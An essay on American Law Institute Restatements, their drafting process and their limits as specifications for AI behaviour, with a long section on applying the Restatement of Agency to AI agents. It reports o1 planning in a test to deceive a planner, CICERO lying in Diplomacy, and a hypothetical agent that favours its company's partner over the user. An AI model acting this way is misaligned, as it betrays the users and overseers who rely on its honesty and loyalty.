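# American Law Institute Restatements as sources for specifying AI behavior

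## What is a Restatement, and how does the ALI decide what it says?

A Restatement is a book in which the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, condenses one area of American judge-made law into numbered rules with comments and examples. Courts and lawyers have consulted these books since the 1930s. More recently, some legal scholars, John Nay first among them, have argued that AI systems could use legal texts to decide how to act when their instructions don't cover a situation. Restatements might serve this purpose, though the ALI didn't write them for it.

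### Fifty versions of the common law

Restatements mostly cover common law, which is law that courts make by deciding cases, rather than statutes that legislatures pass. When a court settles a dispute, it gives its reasons. Later courts in the same state treat those reasons as precedent, and over decades they build up a body of doctrine. But each state has its own courts, and on matters of state common law, one state's highest court doesn't have to follow another's.

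As a result, the law differs more and more between states. Before 2009, Iowa's courts considered whether harm was foreseeable, among other things, when they decided whether a defendant owed the victim a duty of care. Late that year, Iowa removed foreseeability from that question and began to presume a general duty of care outside exceptional cases (Smith, 2023), an approach it took from a Restatement. Arizona's supreme court later rejected the same approach in a case about asbestos fibers that a worker carried home on work clothes, so Arizona's courts do not presume a duty. Steenson (2023) found that this Restatement's treatment of negligence had a varied reception in the courts of several states.

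The ALI's founders set it up in 1923 to deal with this kind of disorder. According to the *Note on the American Law Institute*, one of the incorporators was William Howard Taft, who was then Chief Justice and had earlier been President. Elihu Root, who had run the State Department, was another, as was Charles Evans Hughes, who later became Chief Justice himself. The founders believed that a growing mass of decisions had buried the principles of the common law. Lance Liebman, a later director, wrote that they were "afraid of chaos in a legal world of 48 states", toyed with official codification, found it too untraditional, and invented the Restatement instead. State laws have since become more alike in at least some fields, and DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* counts the three successive Restatements of Agency as significant forces toward convergence.

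The ALI elects its members and limits the number of elected members to 3,000, according to Wikipedia's *American Law Institute*. It chooses judges, practicing lawyers and academics for their professional achievement and interest in improving the law. The rules of the American Law Institute (2025) require members to take a significant part in its work and to exercise independent judgment.

### From the reporter to the vote

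Each project has one or more reporters, who do the writing. Most are law professors, according to the American Law Institute. The director recommends them, and either the Council, a governing body of lawyers, judges and academics, or its executive committee approves the choice.

Next, according to the American Law Institute's *Project Life Cycle*, the reporter writes a Preliminary Draft of a substantial part of the project, and two groups read it. One is the advisers, whom the director picks for their knowledge of the subject. The other is the Members Consultative Group, which is open to any ALI member with a special interest. Neither group can order a change. The reporter may go against a straw vote of the advisers, as long as the Council is told about any significant disagreement. Reporters also receive criticism less formally. The torts scholar Zipursky, who objected to how one Restatement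 handled foreseeability, thanked its reporter, Michael Green, for several years of discussion in person, by telephone and by letter (Zipursky 2009).

Binding decisions start with the Council, which reviews a revised Council Draft and can direct the reporter to make changes. The text then goes to the whole membership as a Tentative Draft at the Annual Meeting in May, where members can move amendments from the floor. They approve the draft in whole or in part, or send it back. If they adopt a substantive position contrary to the Council's, the Council must consider the revision. Both bodies must approve every segment before the ALI publishes it as its own, but once the members have approved a Tentative Draft, lawyers may cite it as the ALI's current position.

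The process takes years. The blog post *ALI approves the "Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Remedies"* (2026) reports that the ALI launched its Restatement on remedies in tort (the law of civil wrongs, especially accidents) in 2019 and approved it in May 2026.

### What reporters weigh when courts disagree

The American Law Institute (2015) instructs its reporters in a handbook, *Capturing the Voice of The American Law Institute*. When drafting black letter, the short rule at the head of each section, reporters generally treat the states as if they were a single jurisdiction. Where the states conflict, the handbook lists four things to consider.

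The reporter first considers how most courts have resolved the issue, and then how the law is trending. If 30 jurisdictions have gone one way but the 20 that looked at the issue most recently went the other, the newer decisions are plainly important too, according to the handbook. The reporter also considers which rule fits best with the broader body of law and, last, which rule is more desirable, where social-science evidence can help. No formula combines these four considerations, and the handbook describes the weighing as "art and not science".

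A reporter may therefore recommend a minority rule. Since 2015, the ALI has required Restatements to disclose and explain any departure from the majority rule, a duty it has linked to the needs of the judges who read them. The majority rule remains the starting point, as the director at the time stressed in the American Law Institute's *Codes and Majority Rules* (2017). The ALI also concedes in the handbook that an unelected body has "no special authority to make major innovations in matters of public policy", and it expects reporters to find support for their choices in sources of law. People have long disputed whether reporters stay within those limits, and so report the law rather than reform it.

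In *Of Immanence and Lizard Lips* (2022), two reporters on the torts Restatement consider whether parents should be immune from suits by their own children. They argue that grand theories of tort law cannot settle the question and that the answer "must be found in the case law, not in Kant."

That works best when the cases are consistent. Doyle (2023), in *The Restatement (Artificial) of Torts*, had ChatGPT-4 summarize leading torts cases and then draft Restatement provisions from the summaries, using a prompt based on the ALI's own style guide. In preliminary results, where the cases showed a general consensus, the model could produce provisions virtually identical to the human ones. Where the cases were inconsistent, it needed specific instructions about why to choose one rule over another, and changing which consideration it prioritized, such as the recent trend or the majority rule, sometimes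 led to quite different provisions. The model is long out of date, but this last finding probably still holds, since the need for someone to weigh these considerations has more to do with the task than with the model.

### One section taken apart

For example, § 3 of the ALI's 2010 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm defines negligence, the legal term for carelessness that can make a person liable. Like other Restatement sections, it contains black letter, comment, illustrations and reporter's notes.

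The black letter comes first, in bold type. H2O's *Breach of Duty* (part of an open online casebook) reproduces the black letter of § 3, which has two sentences. Under the first, negligence means failing to use "reasonable care under all the circumstances". The second lists the primary factors for deciding whether care was reasonable: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would reduce or remove the risk.

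Those factors resemble the ones in a well-known 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, which appears in H2O's *The Modern Negligence Standard*. A barge called the Anna C broke adrift in New York in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had left the evening before. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak, and two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat. To decide whether leaving the barge unattended was negligent, Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent when B < P × L. In a made-up example, if an attendant costs $50 and his absence adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $100,000, then P × L is $100 and the owner should have paid for the attendant.

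The black letter of § 3 lists the three quantities in Hand's formula but omits his inequality. The word "primary" leaves room for other factors, and the black letter gives courts no method for putting numbers on any of them. This is closer to what judges do than Hand's formula is. John Fabian Witt and Karen Tani, whose notes the casebook reprints, observe that judges rarely invoke the cost-benefit test, though many people believe it plays a large unspoken part.

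The comment follows the black letter and explains its terms, rationale, scope and competing considerations. Comment a to § 3 treats "reasonable care" as basically the same standard as the "reasonably careful person", so conduct is measured against that person's judgment rather than the actor's own. Someone who tries hard and still falls short of that standard is negligent. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a landowner built a haystack near his neighbor's cottages, heard repeated warnings over five weeks that it might catch fire, and said he would chance it. The stack ignited and the cottages burned. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. The court rejected this argument because a test tied to each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual".

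Illustrations sit inside the comment. Each is a brief case with a stated result, and reporters often adapt them from real decisions. The American Law Institute's handbook asks for only the facts that matter and suggests writing illustrations in series, changing a single fact each time. Two Pennsylvania decisions about blind pedestrians, *Smith v. Sneller* and *Davis v. Feinstein*, come close to being such a series already. Cut down to the ALI's format, they might read as follows (the wording is invented, not the ALI's):

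> 1. Paul, who is blind, walks alone on a city sidewalk without a cane, a guide dog or a companion. He falls into an open trench. Paul is negligent.
>
> 2. Same facts as Illustration 1, except that Paul taps the ground ahead of him with a cane. A jury may find that Paul used reasonable care.

The same standard applies in both cases, and Paul is blind in both. The cases differ in whether he made a reasonable effort to compensate for his blindness.

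The section ends with notes in which the reporter cites the authorities for the black letter and the comment, discloses the extent of any contrary authority, and identifies the case behind an illustration. For the pair of illustrations above, the reporter would name the two Pennsylvania decisions and explain that the facts had been altered. The notes are the reporter's own work, but the ALI takes responsibility for the black letter and the comment, including the illustrations.

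A developer who pasted only the black letter of § 3, the two sentences in bold type, into an AI system's instructions would give the system very little help. The handbook likewise tells reporters that "Black letter without Comment is incomplete."

### Principles, codes and the AI liability project

The ALI publishes two other kinds of text that look much like Restatements. Its model codes, such as the Model Penal Code, are draft statutes for legislatures to enact. Its Principles are recommendations, mainly to legislatures, government agencies and private actors such as corporations. Readers can often tell the three apart by their verbs. In the Restatement of Contracts, the power to accept an offer "is terminated" when the person who made it dies. The verb would be "shall be" in a code and "should be" in Principles. Reporters phrase Restatement black letter as a judge would announce the law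 because, according to the ALI, a court can then import the wording directly into a decision.

Restatements are primarily for courts, which judge what somebody has already done. An AI system would have to use the same text to decide what to do next.

One current Principles project is about civil liability for AI. The Council approved it in October 2024 (American Law Institute, *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Its reporters are Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale. The project is not a Restatement because, in Geistfeld's view, there are not yet enough decided cases to restate. It covers bodily injury and property damage, according to the ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists judges,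 academics, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among the participants. An American Law Institute meeting notice lists a June 26, 2026 meeting of the advisers and the members' group on a draft. As of early December 2026, only members and participants had access to the drafts.

The project is about who is liable after an AI system has hurt someone. Its results may well lead companies to make safer products. But a principle that assigns a loss to a developer or a user would not specify how the AI system should behave, such as how it should interpret an ambiguous request.

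### Rules, standards and the specification problem

A rule, such as "stop at red", settles the result in advance, while a standard, such as "take reasonable care", requires judgment in each case. In the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), § 3 is a standard and § 14 is much closer to a rule. Under § 14, someone who violates a safety statute without excuse is negligent if the statute aims to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. This doesn't require weighing the likelihood of harm or the burden of precautions. But § 15 excuses a person who took reasonable care in trying to comply, so applying § 14 can still require a judgment about reasonable care.

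A specification for an AI system states how the system should behave, through written principles, examples or a reward. Nobody can list in advance the right action for every situation the system will meet, and legislators have the same problem. In March 1928 two tugs, each towing three coal barges, lost one barge apiece in a gale off New Jersey. With working radio receivers, they would have heard a forecast bad enough to send them into shelter. A federal statute covered radio transmitters, for calling help, but not receivers, and only one towing line supplied receivers to its tugs. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Hand's court held the tugs liable anyway, on the ground that a whole trade can lag behind what prudence requires. The standard of reasonable care covered a case that no rule had anticipated, but the tugs' owner learned only in 1932 what that standard had required in 1928. An AI system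 acting under such a standard would have to work out what it required before acting.

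## How would the Restatement of Agency direct an AI agent?

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as brokers, auctioneers and company officers. It suits an AI assistant better than accident law does, because its central test concerns the moment of decision. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the ALI published in 2006, an agent's authority depends on what the agent, at the time of acting, could reasonably believe the principal wanted, regardless of facts that come out later.

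Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, imagines a user who tells ChatGPT to book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for May 30, 2027. Speedway is hosting the Indianapolis 500 that day, and the highest-rated hotel with a vacancy charges $1,000. An equally well-rated hotel in neighboring Indianapolis costs much less. Boeglin asks which room ChatGPT should book and leaves the question open. He takes most of his agency rules from the Second Restatement of 1958, which the Third has completely superseded, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006). The Third partly answers his question.

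### Whom the assistant works for

Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the "fiduciary" relationship that arises when one person (the principal) shows another (the agent) that the agent is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. Because the relationship is fiduciary, the agent automatically owes the principal a duty of loyalty.

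An agent need not be paid. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a volunteer who repairs a shop's bikes by following the shop's handbook is the shop's agent. Nor does a relationship's label determine whether it is an agency. DeMott explains that a clause disclaiming fiduciary duties has no effect if the agreement sets up the essential structure of an agency.

A human assistant who accepted the hotel request would be the user's agent, but many exchanges with AI systems are different. Boeglin compares Google's Gemini suggesting vacation spots in Puerto Rico to a man on the street giving his opinion, who is nobody's agent. If Gemini then negotiated a room price and processed the payment, it would be acting much more like an agent. The chatbot that the makeup brand Iconic London put on its website to haggle with customers worked mainly for the company.

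For the hotel booking, § 1.01 identifies the user as the person whose wishes count. Sections 2.01 and 2.02 cover how to work out those wishes.

### What the user authorized

Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Section 2.02, which appears in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), extends this to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, and an auctioneer may accept bids.

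Section 2.02 also sets an order for interpreting instructions. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent reads the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the circumstances the agent has notice of, and its fiduciary duty. If this user has always used "best" to mean the best value, an AI agent that knows this should look for value. If it doesn't know, it should probably take "best" to mean the highest rated.

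The instruction names Speedway, so the agent may not quietly book in Indianapolis. Boeglin cites a comment to § 2.02 under which an agent has no authority to disregard instructions unless it is reasonable to believe that the principal wants them disregarded. The user may well have picked Speedway because of the race.

The price is harder to judge because the user set no limit. In another Open Casebook example, a shop owner gives an assistant $5 to fetch a cup of coffee, and the assistant buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the owner's account. The assistant probably had no authority to buy it, since the $5 showed roughly what the owner had in mind. The hotel user gave no such sign, so the AI agent has to look at other circumstances. A race ticket in the user's email makes a $1,000 room plausible, while a history of $150 rooms and a business meeting in town make it doubtful. An AI agent with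 access to the user's inbox could find far more such evidence than a travel agent could, though § 2.02 doesn't settle whether the AI agent has "notice" of every message it could have searched.

Authority to book the room also has limits. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009), a son signed his mother's admission papers at a nursing home, including an arbitration agreement marked at the top as not a condition of admission. Nebraska's supreme court held that the son had authority to sign the mandatory paperwork but not the optional agreement. By the same reasoning, an AI agent authorized to book a room has no authority to sign the user up for optional insurance.

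### Obedience, information and care

Under Section 8.09, an agent must stay within its actual authority and comply with the principal's lawful instructions. If the user had set a limit of $300, the AI agent would not have been allowed to spend $1,000 on the room, even if it predicted that the user would love it. The user can also change the instructions midway. According to DeMott, a principal keeps this power even when using it breaks an earlier contract with the agent.

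Under § 8.11, the agent must make a reasonable effort to inform the principal of facts that are material to the agent's duties. DeMott notes that the agent need not pass on facts if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else, or if the principal doesn't want them. Here the user would want to know about the race, the price and the cheaper hotel nearby, so the AI agent should usually report all three and ask how to proceed.

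Boeglin cites a comment in the Second Restatement that leads to the same result more directly. Under that comment, an agent who should realize that an instruction could have conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act before getting clarification. The Second Restatement has been superseded, but the reasonableness test in § 2.02 probably has the same effect when the agent can ask the user with a single message.

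In 2025, OpenAI had ChatGPT ask for permission before any consequential action. Boeglin considers this wise for an early product but untenable in the long run, because an assistant that always asks isn't much use. Under agency law, an agent already has authority to act when good evidence supports a reasonable belief that the principal wants the action, and it needs to ask only when the evidence doesn't support that belief.

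Suppose, though, that the user is on a plane and only one room is left. The black-letter rules don't settle what the AI agent should do. Its safest course is probably to make a booking the user can cancel and promptly tell the user. If the agent exceeded its authority, the user could still ratify the booking, meaning approve it afterwards. DeMott stresses that ratification requires knowledge of the material facts, so a message with only "your hotel is booked" wouldn't be enough.

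Under § 8.08, an agent must be as careful, competent and diligent as agents in a similar position normally are. An agent who claims special skills must perform at that level. For the hotel, this plainly includes checking the date, the full price and the cancellation terms. It is less clear which agents an AI agent should be compared with. A human travel agent might reasonably check a dozen hotels, while software can check hundreds in seconds. But a human might notice sooner that a request was odd. The principal and agent can raise or lower the standard by agreement, though someone would have to write that agreement.

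### Why paying $450 can be disloyal

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe a case that the rules on authority and obedience seem to permit. A user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within the limit and may never learn of the lower price.

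Under § 8.01, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The user's $500 limit didn't entitle the agent to give away whatever was left under it. The extra $25 benefited the seller and, through the deal, the company. Loyalty also affects how the agent should read the instruction, since § 2.02 includes fiduciary duty in the context, and no reasonable agent would take "under $500" as permission to favor a business partner.

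An agent can be loyal and still choose the more expensive option. Riedl and Desai also imagine an agent who must send a document overnight for at most $100. The agent chooses UPS at $95 over the Postal Service at $75 because of recent problems with the mail. This is within the agent's authority because the choice was made for the principal's sake. An auditor couldn't tell the loyal purchase from the disloyal one by the two receipts alone, and would also need the prices the agent saw and its reasons for choosing.

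Loyalty under § 8.01 is a standard, and more specific duties follow it. Sitkoff (2024) finds this pattern throughout fiduciary law: broad duties of loyalty and care, with narrower rules for situations that keep recurring. In the Restatement these are:

- § 8.02: the agent may not take a material benefit from a third party through its position.
- § 8.03: the agent may not deal with the principal as, or on behalf of, an adverse party.
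- § 8.04: the agent may not compete with the principal or help the principal's competitors.
- § 8.05: the agent may not use the principal's property or confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's.

Under § 8.05, an AI agent could not help the Speedway hotel by revealing that the user holds race tickets and would pay almost anything. Section 8.02 covers the seller's deal, although the payment goes to the company rather than the software. The section fits neatly if the company is the agent and the software is its tool. DeMott adds that an agent who takes a bribe is liable even if the principal can't show harm. On that view, a secret payment would be a breach even if both sellers had charged $450.

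The user could consent, but § 8.06 requires the agent to act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the material facts that would reasonably affect the user's judgment, unless the user already knows them or doesn't want to know them. The consent must also concern a specific transaction, or a type of transaction to be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A line in the terms of service saying the company "may earn commissions" would probably fall short, because it doesn't disclose that the same item was available for $25 less.

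Riedl and Desai use the example to criticize the common formula that AI models should be trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. The $450 purchase looks helpful and harmless. They would add loyalty to the formula, and they apply loyalty even where nobody profits, as when an AI agent picks a more expensive seller because that seller has pledged to end animal cruelty and the agent's training favors such pledges. The user then pays more because of the developer's values, which the user did not choose.

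### What the agent owes the hotel

The hotel is a third party, and agency law protects it mainly by letting it know whom it is dealing with. As Riedl and Desai summarize §§ 6.01 to 6.03, if an authorized agent discloses the principal, the contract is between the principal and the third party. If the agent hides the principal's existence, the third party can hold the agent to the deal. Under § 6.10, an agent also implicitly promises that it has authority, and a third party can sue the agent for losses caused by a lack of authority.

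Section 2.03 adds apparent authority. If the user's own conduct leads the hotel to reasonably believe that the assistant may book, the booking can bind the user even if it exceeds a $300 limit the user set privately. The user would then have a claim against the agent for exceeding the limit.

An AI agent can act as these rules encourage by naming its principal and not overstating its authority. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that reserve restaurant tables and resell them. A restaurant may want to refuse those bots but accept an AI agent that represents a real customer. To do so, it needs agents to disclose honestly whom they represent. In most online shopping, payment systems already supply much of this information.

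Agency law gives less guidance on how to treat the hotel fairly. Boeglin notes that a ChatGPT whose developer had aligned it with the law would not blackmail the hotelier, hack the booking system or harass other guests into canceling. Those prohibitions come from criminal law and tort. Section 8.09 adds only that an agent's duty to obey is limited to "lawful" instructions, so an agent has no duty to obey an instruction to do such things.

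### How much of the alignment problem this covers

Boeglin divides the problem of aligning AI with human aims into four parts. Control is getting a system to adopt human objectives and values while leaving it enough freedom to pursue them. Orientation is deciding whose objectives and values it should adopt. Divination is working out those objectives and values from people's words and actions. Ethics is giving the system the moral outlook it uses when carrying out or refusing a command.

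Agency law is most useful for divination, because section 2.02 provides a procedure for reading an incomplete instruction and decided cases show how it works. Agency law also helps with orientation once somebody has identified the principal. It offers little on ethics beyond limiting obedience to lawful instructions, and Boeglin himself relies mostly on constitutional, criminal and administrative law for ethics.

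Boeglin regards agency law as perhaps the best example of law's approach to control. This seems too generous. Sections 8.01 and 8.09 describe how a controlled agent behaves, but a system can represent those rules and still break them. His own example also shows that the analysis depends on who the principal is. In a 2024 test, researchers told OpenAI's o1 model to maximize economic growth "at all cost". The scenario included a fictional urban planner who valued sustainability above all, and the model planned to deceive the planner about its goals. Boeglin argues that checking the plan against fiduciary duties would have exposed a breach of good faith and an undisclosed conflict of interest. That is right if the planner was the principal. But if the principal was whoever set the growth target, the model was deceiving a third party in its principal's service, and the objection to its plan would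 have to come mainly from outside agency law.

### Software is not a legal agent

The Restatement doesn't treat software as an agent. Section 1.01 requires two persons for an agency relationship, and § 1.04, which defines "person", leaves out computer programs, which count as instruments of the people who use them. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary.

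Boeglin replies by distinguishing compliance, which means meeting the legal duties that apply, from alignment, by which he means using legal norms as a model for behavior whether or not they bind the system. An AI system can't owe a fiduciary duty today, but a developer can still train it to act as a fiduciary would. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) similarly reject applying agency law directly to AI agents and instead treat it as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet".

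This answers the objection from § 1.04. A norm can describe good conduct for a system it doesn't bind, just as a chess program can follow a teacher's advice without being the teacher's pupil. This reasoning doesn't extend to rules meant to make the agent pay. An AI agent that exceeds its authority has no money to compensate the user or the hotel, so a person or company behind it must be liable for those claims.

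A related objection is that conflict-of-interest rules exist because people are tempted, but a program could be indifferent to whether it benefits its user or its maker. Boeglin answers that the maker can still be tempted, and that a bias built into a complex system is hard to detect. The $450 purchase supports his answer, because the company's commercial interest is enough to create the conflict.

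### Liability can't discipline a model

Human agents know that they can lose their commission, profits or job if they are disloyal. Riedl and Desai point out that software faces no such penalties. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

Boeglin proposes adapting legal sanctions for use in AI training. Meta trained an AI system called CICERO to play the strategy game Diplomacy honestly, but it broke deals and told falsehoods on its way to winning. Boeglin suggests that CICERO might have stayed honest if it had received no reward for wins achieved through deception. Withholding the reward copies disgorgement, a legal remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their gains. But whoever assigns the reward has to detect the deception first. In the $450 case, a grader who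 saw only a completed purchase under $500 would reward it.

Desai and Riedl instead rely partly on technical barriers, especially the interfaces programs use to request services from each other. A payment system can reject a purchase above the user's credit limit, whatever the AI agent intended. Such barriers suit limits on authority, where there is a number to check, but they wouldn't stop the $450 purchase, which passes every check on price. So this criticism is partly right. The duty of loyalty can still define what to train for, but it needs technical enforcement and inspection, and legal pressure has to fall on the companies involved.

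### Loyal to whom?

An AI agent's developer trains the model, a deployer builds a product on it and adds hidden instructions, and a user makes requests. Riedl and Desai describe how the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on intended model behavior, ranked platform instructions first, then the developer's (meaning the deployer's), then the user's. They see a risk to loyalty in this order, because a deployer can secretly tell a shopping agent to prefer certain sellers.

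The Restatement has some rules that apply to agents who serve more than one principal. Under § 8.06, an agent who acts for two principals in a transaction between them must tell each about the other, disclose the material facts and deal fairly with both. Subagency, covered in § 3.15, fits the deployer's role better. For example, a brokerage firm is its client's agent, and the trader it appoints is a subagent who owes duties to both the firm and the client. DeMott explains that the duties the firm owes the client also bind the trader. By analogy, a deployer could set an AI agent's working methods but couldn't direct it to betray the user, because the deployer would have no right to do so itself.

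The analogy depends on the deployer having agreed to act for the user, and companies can narrow that role by contract. DeMott describes auction houses that reserve the right to consult experts over a seller's objection, or to cancel a sale when they doubt an attribution. Courts have treated these rights as outside the house's fiduciary duty. A deployer could plausibly reserve a right to refuse dangerous purchases in the same way. A right to favor the deployer's commercial partners is much less certain, because it would undermine the loyalty that makes the assistant an agent.

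This criticism is therefore the most serious of the three for a developer who wants to use the Restatement as a specification. Sections 8.01 to 8.06 explain in detail what loyalty involves once the principal and the scope of the task are known. The developer still has to decide whether a deployer's sales deal may ever outrank the user's interest, and train the model accordingly. Otherwise, a model told only to "be loyal" could justify paying either $425 or $450.

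## Are Restatements accurate and legitimate enough to guide AI?

A developer who trains a model on the Agency Restatement trusts the ALI to have reported the law correctly, or at least to have chosen well where courts disagree. This is fairly safe for agency law because courts have used successive versions of that Restatement for decades. Other Restatements are newer or depart further from existing law, and one Supreme Court justice warned readers not to assume that they describe the law.

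### Nebraska's water

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), Kansas complained that Nebraska had taken too much water from the Republican River, which the states share under a compact. Nebraska exceeded its share by about 17% in 2005 and 2006, and agreed to pay for Kansas's loss of $3.7 million. But water was worth far more on Nebraska's farmland than on Kansas's, so Nebraska would still have profited. The special master, who heard the evidence for the Court, recommended that Nebraska also give up $1.8 million of its gain.

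Nebraska objected, citing § 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment, which lets a court take away the profits of a "deliberate" breach of contract. Nebraska's officials had not set out to break the compact. The majority relied on comment f to the same section, which equates deliberate breach with conscious wrongdoing. That includes going ahead despite a known risk of violating someone's rights, as Nebraska had done. A model given only the black letter of § 39, without the comments, might well have ruled for Nebraska.

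The majority based the award on the Restatement and, at least as much, on the Court's broad powers to enforce compacts between states, which count as federal law once Congress approves them. Justice Thomas dissented from the award and called § 39 a "novel extension" of the law. Justice Scalia joined him and warned more broadly that modern Restatements' authors had given up describing the law and instead set out what they wanted it to be. He would give a section like § 39 no weight as evidence of current law, and he thought it unsafe to assume, without checking, that any Restatement provision "describes rather than revises current law".

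In June 2017, the year after Scalia's death, a unanimous Court cited the same Restatement in another disgorgement case, according to the American Law Institute's *SCOTUS Cites Restitution 3d in Disgorgement Case* (2017). But Scalia's advice to check is sound, for developers as much as for judges, because Section 39 appears in the same bold type as rules that nearly every state follows.

### Forty privacy cases or fifteen

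The Restatement of Consumer Contracts covers the standard terms that businesses write and consumers click through. Its reporters tried to restate the law accurately by counting cases. *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler, 2025) explains that reporters traditionally pick out the leading decisions of the highest state courts, which takes subjective and perhaps ideological judgment when the field is unsettled. These reporters also gathered every decision they could find on each disputed question, including federal and unpublished ones. For each decision, they recorded the court's reasoning and measured how often courts in other states had followed it, though those courts were free to ignore it.

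Law school casebooks cited an early decision that a website's privacy policy could not be a contract. The reporters found 40 cases on the question, and in 35 of them the court either enforced the policy as a contract or signaled that it would if the usual requirements were met.

Klass (2019), in *Empiricism and Privacy Policies in the Restatement of Consumer Contract Law*, reexamined the reporters' data and could not reproduce their figures. He judged only 15 cases relevant, 11 of which supported the reporters, and found little sign of the clear trend they had described.

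Levitin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *The Faulty Foundation of the Draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, then checked the two largest datasets, one on consumers clicking "I agree" and the other on businesses changing their terms after the sale. They reread 186 cases without looking at how the reporters had classified them, and judged nearly half of the "I agree" cases and nearly two-thirds of the changed-terms cases irrelevant. Some were disputes between two businesses, some depended on credit card statutes, and others had been reversed by higher courts. Many of the remaining cases concerned arbitration clauses, so they are weak evidence about other clauses, such as one that lets a business sell its customers' data.

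The reporters, Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler, replied in *Reporters' Statement Concerning Research Methods* that the counting was a "safety check" on principles they had already drawn from leading cases in the ordinary way. They admitted minor errors, including counting one case twice, but argued that the critics' own numbers supported them. Even in the smaller sample, courts had enforced 89% of the "I agree" contracts, and the rest had failed because the business hadn't met the Restatement's conditions. The reporters also accused Klass of ignoring dicta, which are remarks a court doesn't need to decide the case. Klass, in *Final Thoughts on the Draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, agreed that dicta can be relevant evidence of the law.

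The "safety check" claim is the weakest part of this reply, because in 2017 the reporters had written that they based the black letter on these counts. Levitin, Kim and colleagues, in *The Replication Crisis of the Draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, add that the reporters first claimed in the drafts to have done a traditional analysis only after the critics had presented their findings. They also complain that nobody had peer-reviewed any of the six studies behind the draft, because the ALI defers to its reporters as experts and has no procedure for testing statistics.

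Neither recount, though, found that most courts reject the rules. A reviewer in Jotwell, which publishes short reviews of legal scholarship, put support at between a third and a half of the cases, but that total probably includes the irrelevant cases. The reporters seem to have been right about the direction of the law but to have overstated how much evidence they had for it.

Bar-Gill and colleagues argue that a majority of 4 to 1 supports the same rule as a majority of 7 to 1. That may be good enough for a court, but an AI system deciding how to act also needs to know how confident to be in the rule. Suppose a retailer's AI agent wants to add a fee to existing customers' contracts. Section 3 allows a business to change its terms if it presents the change clearly and gives customers a reasonable chance to reject it. The wording doesn't show that critics dismissed most of the cases behind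 this rule. A developer would also have to supply the reporters' notes, which contain the counts.

### A theory that survived in the notes

The notes have a separate problem. In *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, McCoy (2025) describes how an economic theory entered the project and was never fully removed. She advised the project and is one of Levitin's co-authors, so she isn't neutral, but she quotes the drafts at length.

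Courts generally hold consumers to standard terms if the business gave proper notice. The reporters knew from their own research that almost nobody reads such terms, and they doubted that notice protects anyone. They proposed a test of "salience" instead. A term is salient if it affects the buying decisions of a substantial number of consumers, as the price usually does. In the early drafts, a court could strike down an unfair term only if it was not salient, on the theory that competition would keep salient terms fair. Critics objected that courts had never used this concept, and that proving it would take expert testimony few consumers could afford.

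At the annual meeting in May 2019, the members argued until the session ran out of time and approved only § 1, the definitions. A member of the ALI's Council then acted as an intermediary between the reporters and the other participants, and the membership approved a revised draft in 2022. It kept § 2, under which reasonable notice and a chance to read are enough to bind a consumer who agrees to the transaction. After a motion from the floor, the reporters added a new § 4, under which courts interpret standard terms to fit the consumer's reasonable expectations. These sections are hard to reconcile, and McCoy calls the final text "riddled with internal tensions".

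Salience no longer appears in the black letter, but it remains in a comment to § 6 and throughout the reporters' notes. The notes advise courts that they should normally leave prices alone, even "egregiously high" ones. A developer who included the notes to show a model how strong the evidence was would also teach it a theory that opposition within the ALI had forced out of the black letter.

*Of Immanence and Lizard Lips*, written by two torts reporters, says that tort theory plays virtually no role in their drafting. They still have to choose a rule when the cases conflict, and Doyle's 2023 experiment, in which GPT-4 drafted torts provisions, shows how much can depend on that choice.

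Doyle checked GPT-4's drafts against the Second and Third Restatements of Torts. He also proposed using machine drafts to check the human ones, since agreement between the two would tend to show that both are reliable. That inference is doubtful because GPT-4's training data very likely included the Torts Restatements, or at least opinions quoting them. A near-identical draft could therefore come partly from memorization, even though Doyle's system relied only on its own case summaries for substance. The model also made more errors with long cases and complicated rules, though newer models have probably reduced this problem.

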